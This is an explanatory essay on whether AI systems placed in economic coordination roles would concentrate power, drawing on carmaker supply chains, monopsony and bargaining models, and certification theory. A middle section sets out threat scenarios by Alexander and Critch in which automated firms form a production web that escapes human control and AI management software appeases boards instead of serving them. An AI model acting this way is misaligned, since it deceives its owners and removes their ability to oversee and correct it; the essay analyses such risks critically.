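# Would AI systems in an economy's coordination roles concentrate economic power? What market-concentration theory says

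## What a coordination role is, and the argument that an AI in one would gain power

A coordination role is a position in which one party sets the specifications, awards the work and judges the results for many producers. The party in this role, the coordinator, may be a firm, a platform or an AI system. Several writers on AI have argued, in different forms, that AI systems will move into these roles and that economic control will then concentrate around them, even if they own hardly any factories. Much of the argument's plausibility comes from companies that already work this way, so it helps to examine one example, the carmaker, before considering an AI in the same role.

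### What a carmaker decides for its suppliers

A car has about 30,000 parts, and the carmaker makes only some of them. Suppliers account for 60 to 70 percent of the manufactured cost of a combustion-engine car, according to an S&P Global Mobility estimate published in Automotive Engineering (2022). Toyota buys directly from about 400 firms in Japan. One of these makes a headlight but buys the lens from a second company, which has a third finish the surface with a coating from a fourth. According to *Suppliers, Not Subcontractors* (2024), an article on Toyota's own news site, Toyota Times, all these layers together total around 60,000 firms and about 7 trillion yen of orders a year.

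Toyota is a lead firm, meaning it sits at the top of a supply chain, designs the product and selects the suppliers. It has four sources of power over work it does not do itself: it writes the specifications, awards the contracts, sees data from all its direct suppliers, and can shut a supplier out.

Specifying a part involves more than drawing it. Carmakers order components for one particular model, and Helper and Munasib (2022), in *Economies of Scope and Relational Contracts*, give the example of a door latch: a lighter one costs less, but nobody knows whether it will hold until the design of all the surrounding parts is settled. Specifications also cover how the supplier runs its factory. General Motors (GM) requires its suppliers to test error-proofing devices at the start of every shift and to keep part-approval records for fifty years after production ends. SMR (2025), a parts maker,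 passes these demands on to its own suppliers, so GM shapes the daily routine of firms it has no contract with. Under a sister company's manual, SMP's *General Motors Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025), a supplier also needs written approval or a waiver before it puts a design change into production.

Carmakers award supply contracts with price in mind. Toyota treats the price of a car as set by the market and seeks its profit by cutting costs. The National Audit Office (2013), the British public auditor, recorded that Toyota starts from a target price for the vehicle and considers it normal for losing bidders to bear the cost of bidding. S&P Global describes a GM programme in which evaluating a supplier, agreeing terms and awarding the contract can take up to 20 weeks in total. After the award, GM reanalyses the supplier's costs every year to look for savings.

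A carmaker can compare the costs and defects of hundreds of suppliers, while each supplier knows only its own. GM grades suppliers on a scale it calls the Sourceability Level, and a plant that falls below level 3 must upload an assessment of its quality system to GM's database and close the gaps within 60 days. At least in Japan, the law limits this power. Toyota may discuss prices only with its direct suppliers, because what the next layer charges them is confidential and interfering could count as abuse of a superior bargaining position. Toyota can therefore look into the books of only some hundreds of the 60,000 firms in its supply chain.

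A buyer can exclude a supplier through a formal process. When a supplier drops below level 3, GM's complaint starts a process that can end in the loss of its certificate under IATF 16949, the car industry's quality standard. Other carmakers require the same certificate, so a supplier may lose business elsewhere because of one customer's complaint. But a buyer seldom has to go that far. Helper and Munasib point out that a carmaker which keeps its suppliers at arm's length benefits from a reputation for taking orders away from expensive suppliers. Other carmakers rely much less on this threat. In data on American imports from 1997 to 2015, Japanese carmakers had fewer than half as many suppliers per part as American ones, and their relationships lasted almost 70 percent longer.

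Toyota and GM illustrate how much power these levers can give a buyer over its suppliers. Kazunari Kumakura, Toyota's purchasing chief, told Toyota Times that smaller suppliers often think: "If that's what Toyota said, that's what we have to do." At the time, Toyota's staff were coaching suppliers in how to ask Toyota for higher prices. GM, by contrast, has sought more control over prices. *GM's New Purchase Order "Program Extension Clause" Sparks Debate*, a note by the law firm Foley, reports that in September 2025 GM began inserting a clause that lets it extend a contract repeatedly, six months at a time, and set the price itself if talks fail. Foley doubts that the clause is fully enforceable, and GM still owes its suppliers good faith. Even so, GM thought it could insert the clause without negotiation, which is evidence of its power over suppliers.

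### Other coordinators, and a borderline case

A general contractor on a building site has the same powers, but only for about as long as the project lasts. It divides the architect's plans into packages, takes bids from electricians and plumbers, monitors everyone's progress, holds back the last payment until the work passes inspection, and can choose not to hire a poor subcontractor again. When the building is finished, the subcontractors move on, often to a competing contractor.

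An online marketplace coordinates sellers without commissioning them. Its listing and delivery rules specify what sellers must do. It awards sales by ranking search results, since buyers mostly choose from what they see first. It has the sales records of every shop on the site, while each shop has only its own, and it can suspend an account overnight.

A price-reporting service such as Platts is a borderline case under the definition. Platts gathers bids, offers and completed trades in crude oil and publishes a daily price that buyers and sellers write into their contracts. It decides which grades of oil count and whose bids it accepts as evidence, so it specifies, sees and excludes, but it doesn't award orders to drillers. An AI system that only advised firms on prices would, much like Platts, influence terms but have little say over who produces.

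### Economic power, market power and concentration

The claim that coordinators would gain "power" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Economic power is the ability to determine what others produce, on what terms and for whom. Market power is the narrower ability to hold prices above, or payments to suppliers below, the competitive level without losing customers or suppliers. A carmaker that dictates how a supplier runs its inspections exercises economic power even if it pays a competitive price. *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (Syverson 2019) measures a seller's market power by the gap between its price and its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. *Markups and Markdowns* (Syverson 2024) calls the buyer's counterpart a markdown, which is the gap between what an input adds to the buyer's revenue and what the buyer pays for it.

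Market concentration is different again. It describes how far a market's sales or purchases lie with a few parties, and the usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms give

$$25^2 + 25^2 + 25^2 + 25^2 = 2{,}500,$$

while four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give

$$70^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 = 5{,}200.$$

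A market with a single firm scores 10,000. American authorities generally consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, so both examples qualify. Because the index squares each firm's market share, it is sensitive to one large firm, and the second market scores about the same as a market with two equal firms.

In one standard model the index does track market power. Suppose firms sell an identical good and compete by choosing how much to make (economists call this Cournot competition). Syverson derives the average margin, as a fraction of the price, as

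$$L = \frac{\mathrm{HHI}}{\varepsilon},$$

where the HHI now runs from 0 to 1 and ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent. With ε at 2, the four equal firms earn an average margin of 12.5 percent of the price and the lopsided market earns 26 percent.

Syverson's larger point is that a market can become more concentrated while each firm in it loses power over price, because concentration is a result of competition and fiercer competition can raise it. Syverson shows this with a model in which firms have different costs and sell products that are imperfect substitutes. When buyers become more willing to switch, high-cost firms lose sales fastest, low-cost firms gain market share, and margins fall. In the version Syverson works through, the average margin is proportional to the cube root of a parameter for how hard the products are to substitute, so cutting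 that parameter to an eighth of its value halves the margin.

A coordinator with 70 percent of a market might be good at the job, and might lose the business as soon as it abused its position. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, explains in *Control of abusive practices* that a company's room for manoeuvre is limited as long as its suppliers and customers can go elsewhere. Carlton (2020), in *Some Observations on Claims That Rising Market Power Is Responsible for U.S. Economy Ills*, cites the economist Harold Demsetz's 1973 argument that concentration rises when efficient firms expand, and finds evidence of this in recent American data. But Carlton also notes that firms seem to have kept the productivity gains as wider margins instead of lowering prices.

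The opposite case, in which a firm has a small market share but power over a trading partner, matters more for coordination roles. A carmaker with 5 percent of car sales might buy 60 percent of one seat maker's output, made with tooling that fits only that carmaker's models. The carmaker adds little to the HHI for cars, but the seat maker depends on its orders. German law calls this relative market power, which Haucap, Kerber and colleagues (2019) describe as an imbalance between two particular firms, one of which has no reasonable alternative to the other. The law does not require proof of power over the market as a whole, and it also covers platforms whose services other companies depend on.

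Germany's cartel office applied this rule to the supermarket chain Edeka in 2014. After taking over its rival Plus in 2008, Edeka had asked makers of sparkling wine for the better terms they had given Plus, and for other bonuses. The office decided that these demands abused the suppliers' dependence, and the Federal Court of Justice later agreed, as Mondaq's *German Federal Court of Justice Rules That Edeka's Request for Wedding Rebates Was Abusive* reports. The prohibition protects dependent suppliers of any size, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2018), so even a large company can count as dependent. The Oireachtas' *The Supermarkets* (2001), an Irish parliamentary report, describes an official British inquiry into five big chains that competed with one another. The inquiry judged 27 of their practices towards suppliers to be against the public interest.

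Concentration can also be a poor measure of power in the labour market. Hershbein, Macaluso and Yeh compared the concentration of employment with their estimates of how far employers hold wages below what workers add to revenue, and found that the two moved differently over time. Concentration still matters. Sturgeon and co-authors describe how it gives power to a few large lead firms in the car industry. But counting coordinators is not enough to judge their power, because the count doesn't show whether the people under them can leave.

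### The argument in five premises

With the terms apart, the argument that AI coordinators would gather a disproportionate share of economic power takes five steps.

1. Competition leads firms to hand coordination roles to AI. If software can evaluate a supplier and settle the contract in an afternoon, a carmaker that needs 20 weeks for the same steps is at a disadvantage.
2. The role confers power over suppliers.
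3. There will be few coordinators. The writer Wei Dai, for one, has argued that AI would allow far larger organisations than people can run.
4. Control will rest with the AI or its owner and not with many people.
5. Existing checks, such as competition law and the entry of new rivals, will not undo this.

The carmakers are decent evidence for premise 2 and say nothing about premise 1, since people run their purchasing departments. They also show how much depends on premise 3. If AI coordinators turn out like general contractors, numerous and easy to leave, then each may push its suppliers around a little and no large share of the economy ends up anywhere in particular. Nor does premise 3 follow from premise 1. If every carmaker can rent an equally good purchasing system, all of them may adopt one and there will be as many carmakers as before. (Attention would then shift to whoever supplies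 the system.)

Premise 4 uses "or" to join two different predictions. Suppose a carmaker lets an AI system choose its suppliers. In the first prediction, the system pursues the company's goals more effectively than its managers did. It finds the cheapest acceptable bid and accurately predicts how much each supplier will concede, and the gains go to the shareholders. Fewer people then hold a familiar kind of power, and this can happen without any fault in the AI. In the second, the managers keep the right to overrule the system but can no longer tell when they should, because it has all the data and they are out of practice at making these decisions. The system's own criteria then determine what gets made and by whom, and those criteria may differ from any the owners would have chosen.

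Rising profits at firms with AI coordinators would support the version in which owners gain. They would also count somewhat against the version in which the AI gains, since an owner who collects the profits has presumably kept some control. Awards that nobody at the company can explain or reverse would support this second version.

### Alexander's and Critch's scenarios

Both versions appear in earlier writing about AI, though the best-known scenarios lean towards the second. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, each time because doing so is profitable. Then a fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and its customers become trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Alexander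 imagines this happening everywhere, until the economy grows by every usual measure but serves nobody. In the smallest case, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other forever.

Alexander raises the main objection himself. People founded the first companies to sell things to people, later companies exist to supply those, and every chain of ownership ends with human shareholders. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. It could arise only by accident, perhaps through a hundred layers of firms that each make small mistakes in serving the next. Alexander does not expect this to happen, mainly because he thinks superintelligence would arrive too suddenly for an economy to form around it.

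*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), adds to the mechanism with a story about competing technology companies that sell "management assistant" software. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind, and the most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction and utilities, faster than any human bank or regulator can follow. Critch calls the result a production web. Goods become very cheap, but board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and the web eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In a third, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules lose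 business to lenient ones. All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives events, regardless of who takes each step. Critch's collaborator, commenting as tkgilbert, recommended focusing more on roles and market structure in such cases, and less on what particular firms do.

Neither scenario contains a dominant coordinator. Critch's web consists of many companies, and people lose control of it without premise 3 ever coming true. Later writers discussed this possibility as gradual disempowerment. The story also shows why the distinction between economic power and market power matters in practice. American competition law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges companies largely by how they affect consumers, so a court would find very little to object to in a production web that sells everything cheaply. The web would determine what the economy produces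 without charging the high prices by which authorities usually recognise power.

The two scenarios support some of the five premises better than others. Both are stories, with no estimate of how strong the competitive pressure would be or how long any step would take. Critch's account of premise 1 is persuasive as far as it goes, since firms do copy rivals who cut costs. His story gives weaker support to the version of premise 4 in which the AI gains. A company whose software served its shareholders faithfully could automate just as fully, join the same web and trade on the same terms, so competition alone does not explain why the owners should end up with nothing. The story explains that only if the boards are confused and owners cannot tell a system that works for them from one that keeps them content.

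## Awarding work: the bargaining power of whoever chooses the suppliers

The argument's second premise is that a coordination role confers power over suppliers. How much power it confers depends on how easily each side could replace the other, which economists have models to quantify. Among the carmakers, GM sets the terms and its suppliers mostly accept them. But many companies that award work pay full price for it, and a few depend on their suppliers far more than their suppliers depend on them.

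### What a dominant buyer pays

Suppose a carmaker buys 1,000 seats a day from many small workshops and pays them all $200 a seat. The workshops supply 2 percent more seats for every 1 percent rise in the price, so to get ten more seats a day, the carmaker has to raise the price by half a percent, to $201. The ten extra seats cost $2,010, but the carmaker also has to pay an extra dollar for each of the 1,000 seats it was already buying. The total cost of expanding is therefore $3,010, or about $300 per additional seat. The carmaker will stop at 1,000 seats if one more is worth only about $300 to it, even though it pays the workshops $200 a seat.

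In general, let w be the price, q the quantity and e the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the quantity on offer rises when the price rises by 1 percent. One more unit costs the buyer the price of that unit plus the increase on all the others:

$$w + q\,\frac{dw}{dq} = w\left(1 + \frac{1}{e}\right).$$

A buyer that wants the largest profit expands until this cost equals v, the amount the last unit is worth to it. Solving for the price gives

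$$w = \frac{e}{1+e}\,v.$$

The buyer pays half of what the last unit is worth when e is 1, two thirds when e is 2, and 90 percent when e is 9. The buyer also buys too little. A seat that would cost a workshop $220 to make and be worth $280 to the carmaker never gets made, because buying it would raise the price the carmaker pays for all the others.

The same formula applies to employers, who buy labour, and the best measurements come from labour markets. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, used administrative data on American factories and found that an additional worker brought in, on average, 1.53 times what the worker earned. Workers therefore received about 65 cents of each additional dollar they brought in. Under the formula, an employer would pay that share if e were about 1.9. Across manufacturing, the gap between what workers brought in and what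 they earned narrowed between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, then widened sharply.

Since e measures how suppliers respond to one particular buyer, it can be low even in an industry that could easily expand. One reason is a lack of other buyers. If a carmaker cuts the price it pays for seats, a workshop within reach of ten carmakers can sell to any of the other nine, but a workshop near a single carmaker can only make fewer seats or close.

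The other reason is investment that is useful to only one buyer. Suppose an order of door latches is worth 30 to a carmaker. The supplier must spend 10 on materials and labour and 12 on a mould that fits no other car, which leaves a gain of 8 to share. Once the supplier has bought the mould, it can't recover the 12, so it is better off accepting any price above 10 than refusing the order. If the two sides then split the remaining 20 equally, the price is 20 and the supplier, having spent 22, loses 2. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that expects it won't buy the mould, and both sides miss a deal that could have benefited them.

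A contract that fixes the price beforehand solves the hold-up problem when both sides know what they will need. Carmakers often don't know, as in Helper and Munasib's example of the door latch. Hold-up can also hurt the buyer. If only one firm has the mould for a latch, a carmaker whose assembly line is waiting for that latch is in a poor position to argue about the price.

### Dividing the value of one job

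The monopsony formula assumes that the buyer pays every supplier the same price. A carmaker or building contractor negotiates each contract separately and can pay one supplier more without raising what it pays the others, so a bargaining model fits better. The Shapley value is a standard rule for dividing what a group earns together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) applies it to landlords and peasants, and to traders who each hold one glove of a pair.

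Under this rule, each party receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to what the group can earn together when the parties join one at a time. The average is taken over every order in which they could join.

A job worth 30 needs one coordinator and any one of three interchangeable suppliers. The four arrive in random order, and each one's value is the average amount it adds on arrival. The coordinator adds nothing if it arrives first, because there is nobody to do the work, and the full 30 otherwise. It arrives first a quarter of the time, so its value is three quarters of 30, or 22.5. A supplier adds 30 only if it arrives second, right after the coordinator. This happens in one of every twelve orders, so each supplier's value is 2.5.

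Changing the circumstances changes the division a great deal:

| Circumstances, with each job worth 30 | Each coordinator | Each of three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator, interchangeable suppliers | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Two coordinators competing for the same job | 9 | 4 |
| Two coordinators with a job each | 19.5 | 7 |
| One coordinator, each supplier adds 10 | 15 | 5 |
| One coordinator, job fails without any one supplier | 7.5 | 7.5 |

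When two coordinators compete for the same job, a coordinator adds 30 only if it finds at least one supplier in the room and no rival. That is so in three orders out of ten, hence 9. The lone coordinator's share has fallen by more than half because someone else could have organised the work. If the second coordinator brings a job of its own, the first loses little, but each supplier's share nearly triples. (These figures come from Shapley's glove market, with two traders on the short side and three on the long one.)

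If each of three suppliers adds 10 that nobody else can add, and the parties join in random order, the coordinator joins after one and a half suppliers on average and so gets 15 of the total 30. If the job fails when any one supplier is missing, all four parties are equally indispensable and share equally.

The coordinator awards the work in every case, but its share ranges from 7.5 to 22.5, so the position alone doesn't determine how much power it has. The coordinator is powerful when its suppliers are replaceable and no rival can coordinate the work. With ten interchangeable suppliers instead of three, a sole coordinator would get about 27.3 of the 30.

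A LessWrong post, *worked examples of shapley values*, shows how one surplus worker can increase an owner's bargaining power. A factory has ten workstations and ten workers, each of whom produces $500 a day. The Shapley value gives each worker $250 and the owner $2,500. If an eleventh worker joins without a workstation, output stays the same, but the owner's share rises to $2,708 and each worker's falls by a sixth, to $208. Workers get more when they have alternatives. With only the original ten workers, if each could earn $100 a day alone, each would get $300 from the factory and the owner would get $2,000.

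The Shapley value is an average of contributions, and real negotiations may produce a different split. It also gives the crowded side of a market more than pure competition would. As Shapley points out, pure competition would drive the price of whatever is in oversupply to zero, so three equally good bidders for one job would compete away their 2.5. The model also assumes that everybody knows what the job is worth, but a carmaker usually knows more about this than its suppliers do.

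The same arithmetic would apply if an AI system awarded tenders, but the buyer's share could change. If the system could vet unfamiliar suppliers much faster than a purchasing department can, more suppliers would count as replaceable and the buyer's share would rise. The suppliers' own software might find them new customers just as quickly, though, which would tend to lower the buyer's share.

### How suppliers fare under large buyers

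US customs records show both forces. Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Power in Firm-to-Firm Trade*, compared the prices that the same foreign supplier charged different American importers for the same product in the same year. The goods were used in further production and sold repeatedly between firms with no common owner. Prices were lower when the importer took a larger share of the supplier's output, and higher when the supplier provided a larger share of the importer's purchases. They estimated the importers' bargaining power at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly four times that of the suppliers.

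They also found that in the short run, suppliers' costs rise by about 1.2 percent for every 1 percent increase in output. That corresponds to an e of about 0.8, at which a textbook monopsonist would pay only 45 percent of what the last unit was worth to it. But the estimate is for existing factories, and suppliers can build new ones given time.

The study's model takes as given who trades with whom, and assumes that when talks break down each side falls back on its existing partners. It therefore leaves out the threat to give an order to a new supplier, which is most of a purchasing department's leverage. Some of the 0.8 may reflect that threat. Suppliers also make concessions for reasons other than pressure on their margins. In continuing relationships, suppliers absorbed about 30 percent of the 2018 tariffs, according to Alviarez and colleagues, but mostly because smaller orders made each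 unit cheaper to produce.

Lower prices for a supplier can also mean lower wages for its workers. *Wage Stagnation and Buyer Power* (Wilmers 2018) studies this using companies' disclosures of their major customers. Since 1978, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10 percent of their revenue. The average listed manufacturer received about 10 percent of its revenue from such customers in the early 1980s and more than 25 percent in 2014. In a summary of the research for Equitable Growth, *The links between stagnating wages and buyer power in U.S. supply chains*, Wilmers reports that wages at a supplier were 1.2 percent lower when its reliance on large buyers was 10 percent higher. The pattern held after controlling for productivity and for bargaining within the firm.

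Struggling firms might both cut wages and turn to big customers, so Wilmers looked at mergers between buyers, which suppliers don't choose. Wilmers told MIT Sloan that when large buyers merged, wages fell at their manufacturing and logistics suppliers. Buyer power explains this much better than a change in the suppliers' strategy does. Wages also fell further the longer a relationship lasted. This fits hold-up, but Wilmers attributes it to social distance, arguing that outside buyers can ignore what suppliers' workers consider fair because they never have to face them.

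Wilmers attributes only around 10 percent of the wage stagnation at listed companies since the 1970s to large buyers, though this still affects many people. The data do not cover privately owned suppliers, which include most of the small ones.

### General Motors and the cost of replaceable suppliers

From the 1950s to the early 1990s, American carmakers bought each part from as many as six to eight firms, usually on one-year contracts, and chose mainly on price. If a buyer's power comes from having replaceable suppliers, this arrangement should have given the carmakers a lot of it. A GM purchasing manager explained in 1993 that the company had no need to understand its suppliers' technology: "we let the market tell us". Helper and Henderson (2014), who quote this remark in a history of GM's decline, blame the decline partly on this way of buying.

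Purchased parts made up 70 percent of GM's costs, while direct labour made up 10 percent, so purchasing failures were expensive. Helper and Henderson cite research in which parts from Japanese suppliers had about a tenth as many defects as parts from American ones. National differences between suppliers could explain that gap, but not the one among American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and American carmakers. Between 1990 and 1996, the average such supplier cut its defects by 50 percent for Toyota but by only 26 percent for its largest American customer.

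These suppliers evidently knew how to improve, and improved more for the customer they expected to keep. Toyota specified a part's outer dimensions and required performance, and let the supplier design the rest around its own machines. Suppliers to the Japanese carmakers were more likely to employ designers and to pay for quality training. When Helper surveyed GM's suppliers in 1984, they did not expect the relationship to last. By 1989 they rated GM the most dependable of the three big American carmakers, but by 1993 they had again decided they couldn't trust it.

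GM also had less bargaining power than one would expect from its list of bidders. In the 1980s the average part changed at least once after the carmaker had ordered it. When an American carmaker changed a specification, it also had to change the contract, and suppliers could often charge a lot to agree. A Japanese carmaker asked for the change, and the two sides agreed on payment later.

Toyota was still a demanding customer. It collected more data on its suppliers than GM did, pressed them for lower costs every year, and reduced or ended its orders from those that fell behind. It had fewer suppliers to play off against one another but arguably more influence over what each one did. Neither the HHI nor the monopsony formula measures that kind of power.

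GM's share of the American car market fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. Helper and Henderson give several other reasons, including unattractive designs and unproductive assembly plants, so GM's treatment of its suppliers explains only part of the fall, and nobody has measured how much. Still, the case suggests that a coordinator that exploits its suppliers too hard can lose to a rival that doesn't. This check works only if a rival exists. Without Toyota and Honda, the purchasing department would have looked very effective, because American drivers would have kept buying GM's cars despite their many defective parts.

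### When suppliers have the stronger hand

Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon, in *The Governance of Global Value Chains* (2005), offer a way to predict which suppliers a lead firm can dominate. They look at how complex the specifications are, whether the lead firm can codify them (write them down so that a stranger could follow them), and how capable the suppliers are. Different combinations produce five kinds of relationship:

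| Relationship | Complexity of the specifications | Ease of codifying them | Suppliers' capability | Balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Low | High | High | Either side can leave cheaply |
| Modular | High | High | High | Fairly even, and switching is easy |
| Relational | High | Low | High | Each depends on the other |
| Captive | High | High | Low | The lead firm dominates |
| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low | The lead firm does the work itself |

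The clothing industry shows how suppliers can move between these categories. Contractors in East Asia began by sewing to detailed instructions from foreign buyers. As the contractors learned to source cloth and manage whole orders, the buyers came to rely on their skill, and the relationship changed from captive to relational.

AI matters in this typology mainly because it could codify knowledge. Much of what Toyota's engineers and suppliers know about each other's work is hard to write down, which protects the suppliers because a newcomer could not simply read it. Software that could put this knowledge into a specification would remove that protection. Capable suppliers should then move into modular relationships and be able to sell to other customers too. But if suppliers are weak, a lead firm that once had to make a part itself could hand it to a captive supplier. Because the technology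 would spread power in some industries and concentrate it in others, the typology gives no general reason to expect AI coordinators to dominate their suppliers. It is also based largely on case studies and does not estimate how much money changes hands in each category.

A supplier that nobody can replace may have more power than any of its customers. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are enormous companies with many suppliers, but none of them can buy these machines from anyone else. In the Shapley example, one indispensable supplier facing three interchangeable customers gets 22.5 of 30, the same as the lone coordinator got before.

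Only a few companies can afford ASML's machines, however, so losing one customer would hurt it. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay to develop the technology. This was a sensible answer to hold-up, because ASML did not have to bear the whole cost of machines that so few firms would buy, and the customers gained a stake in a supplier they would depend on. An AI coordinator that needed scarce chips or computing capacity would also depend on suppliers it could not easily replace.

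### Customers who benefit and suppliers who combine

Large buyers can reasonably argue that they bargain on behalf of their customers. A coal mine adds a margin to its costs, and the power plant that burns the coal adds another, so electricity costs more than it would if one company owned both. Economists call this double marginalisation. A plant that negotiates a lower coal price removes some of the first margin, and can then profit by generating more electricity and selling it for less. But if the mine's costs rise with output and the plant pushes the coal price too low, the mine produces less coal and the price of electricity rises again.

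Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, show that output rises as the buyer gains power, up to an intermediate level of power, and then falls. At that level, the buyer's and supplier's power cancel out, and output is as high as if they had maximised their joint profit. The level is higher when the buyer's own customers are insensitive to price, and lower when the supplier's costs rise steeply.

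Demirer and Rubens applied this to coal sold to Texas power plants between 2005 and 2014. The plants' bargaining power averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were clearly the stronger side. But for most pairs of mine and plant, it was below the level that would have cancelled out the mine's power. They attribute 74.9 percent of the lost output to the mines' power as sellers and 25.1 percent to the plants' power as buyers. A buyer's customers can therefore benefit if it gains bargaining power, even when it already has most of it.

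This is good evidence against treating buyer power as harmful in itself. It is weaker evidence that suppliers are safe, because the model leaves out investment and innovation, which GM's method of buying damaged. The model also gives no special weight to the supplier's workers. Wilmers (2019) suggests that competition authorities could consider suppliers' wages alongside consumer prices when a merger creates a dominant buyer. A coordinator that decides which suppliers survive has economic power over them, even if customers receive all the savings.

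Suppliers can also defend themselves by combining. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power on one side of a market tends to lead the other side to organise against it, as when workers form a union against a large employer. He called this countervailing power. If the three interchangeable suppliers in the Shapley example bargain as one, the coordinator can no longer do without them, and together they get 15 of the 30 instead of 7.5.

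Some suppliers gain nothing by combining, and others lose. Three suppliers who each add 10 get 15 in total whether they bargain separately or as a group. Three suppliers who can each stop the job get 22.5 in total separately but only 15 as a group, because they then have one veto instead of three. Countervailing power is most valuable to the suppliers a coordinator can most easily replace, but they also find it hardest to organise, since an outsider can always take the work. Shapley noticed a cruder tactic for a market with one seller too many. The sellers could arrange for two of them to withdraw, with or without compensation, so that sellers become the scarce side.

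Suppliers' gains can come at the public's expense. Demirer and Rubens calculate that if American construction workers formed a union, output would be highest with the employers' bargaining power at 0.42 out of 1, slightly in the union's favour. For Chinese tobacco leaf, output would be highest with the buyers' bargaining power at 0.92. A cooperative of tobacco farmers would therefore probably reduce output by adding its own margin, although the farmers might well be better off.

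Galbraith's countervailing power does not always emerge, and a large buyer can help prevent it. Farris Fashion, a shirt maker in Arkansas, came to sell everything it made to Walmart. In 1990 a textile union tried to organise its workers. According to the historian Nelson Lichtenstein, as relayed by Equitable Growth, the owner gathered the workers and told them to give up the idea because Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, "wouldn't buy union goods".

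## Setting quality rules: the power of whoever certifies and grades

A buyer's power normally extends only to its own orders. If GM rejects a supplier's door latches, Toyota can still buy them. But if the supplier loses its IATF 16949 quality certificate, it can lose its other customers too. Whoever controls such a certificate can affect trade between firms it never deals with, even without a factory or purchasing budget.

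Graders also decide how much of what they know to pass on. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use. The EnergyGuide label, which is required on large appliances, gives the actual consumption and the expected cost. Private certifiers often prefer pass-or-fail labels like Energy Star. According to the economics paper *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue such labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

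### Why a certifier can earn more by revealing less

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that withholding results can be the most profitable policy for a certifier with no competitors. To see why, suppose each seller has one good, worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Only the seller knows a good's value. Sellers have no use for the goods, and buyers compete, so each good sells for what buyers expect it to be worth, which is $50 without a certifier.

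Now a single certifier offers exact grades for a fee of $25. The owner of a $90 good pays the fee, sells for $90 and keeps $65. The owner of a $30 good doesn't buy a grade. The cutoff is $50, where a seller gets $25 with or without a grade, because ungraded goods are now worth $25 on average. Half of the sellers buy a grade, so the certifier earns $12.50 per good on the market. No other fee for exact grades would earn it more.

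The certifier earns more from a certificate that shows only that a good has passed a very low standard. If buyers assume that anything uncertified is worthless, all sellers need the certificate, even the best ones. Certified goods are worth about $50 on average and sell for that, so the certifier can charge almost $50, four times what it earned from exact grades. Buyers learn almost nothing and pay the same as before, but nearly all the money now goes to the certifier.

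The result depends on buyers' suspicion of uncertified goods. If buyers assumed these goods were of average quality, no seller would pay for a certificate. This suspicion can itself do damage. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification may cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse, and that this effect accounts for more of the harm than the cost of the certificates does.

The example also takes quality as given. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose how much to invest in quality, the certifier has to reveal something about it, or they would have no reason to invest. Albano and Lizzeri's *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (1997) found that a monopoly certifier would then issue noisy signals, and that producers would choose the same quality as they would for a single dominant buyer who designed their incentives.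 In this model, the certifier therefore has as much control over quality as an only customer would.

Certifiers look less secretive in newer theory. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) allows for sellers who give up more when they part with a better good. The profit-maximising certifier in this model ensures that only some sellers learn the quality of their goods. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller without a certificate has a bad result or no result, and the market gets partial information.

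Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose a second certifier offers exact grades for $5. The owner of the $90 good, who was keeping almost nothing, can now keep $85. As the best sellers leave, the average good with the first certificate gets worse, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to leave too. Competition may not have this effect, because the newcomer's grades are worth paying for only if buyers trust them. Carmakers that already require one certificate in their contracts may have little interest in a second.

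### Standards that cost a rival more

A quality rule can shift business from one firm to another even if the grader applies it honestly. Suppose an established firm sells 500,000 latches a year, which cost it $20 each to make, and a newcomer sells 20,000, which cost it $18 each. If both charge $21, the established firm earns $500,000 a year and the newcomer $60,000. The established firm then persuades an industry committee to require a yearly test programme that costs each firm $100,000.

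The programme costs the established firm 20 cents per latch and the newcomer $5. The newcomer now loses $40,000 a year and closes, even though its latches had been cheaper to make. If the established firm takes over its customers and raises the price to $21.50, it earns $680,000 after paying for the tests. At the old price, the newcomer would have needed to sell more than about 33,300 latches to survive, so the rule mainly hurts firms that are still small.

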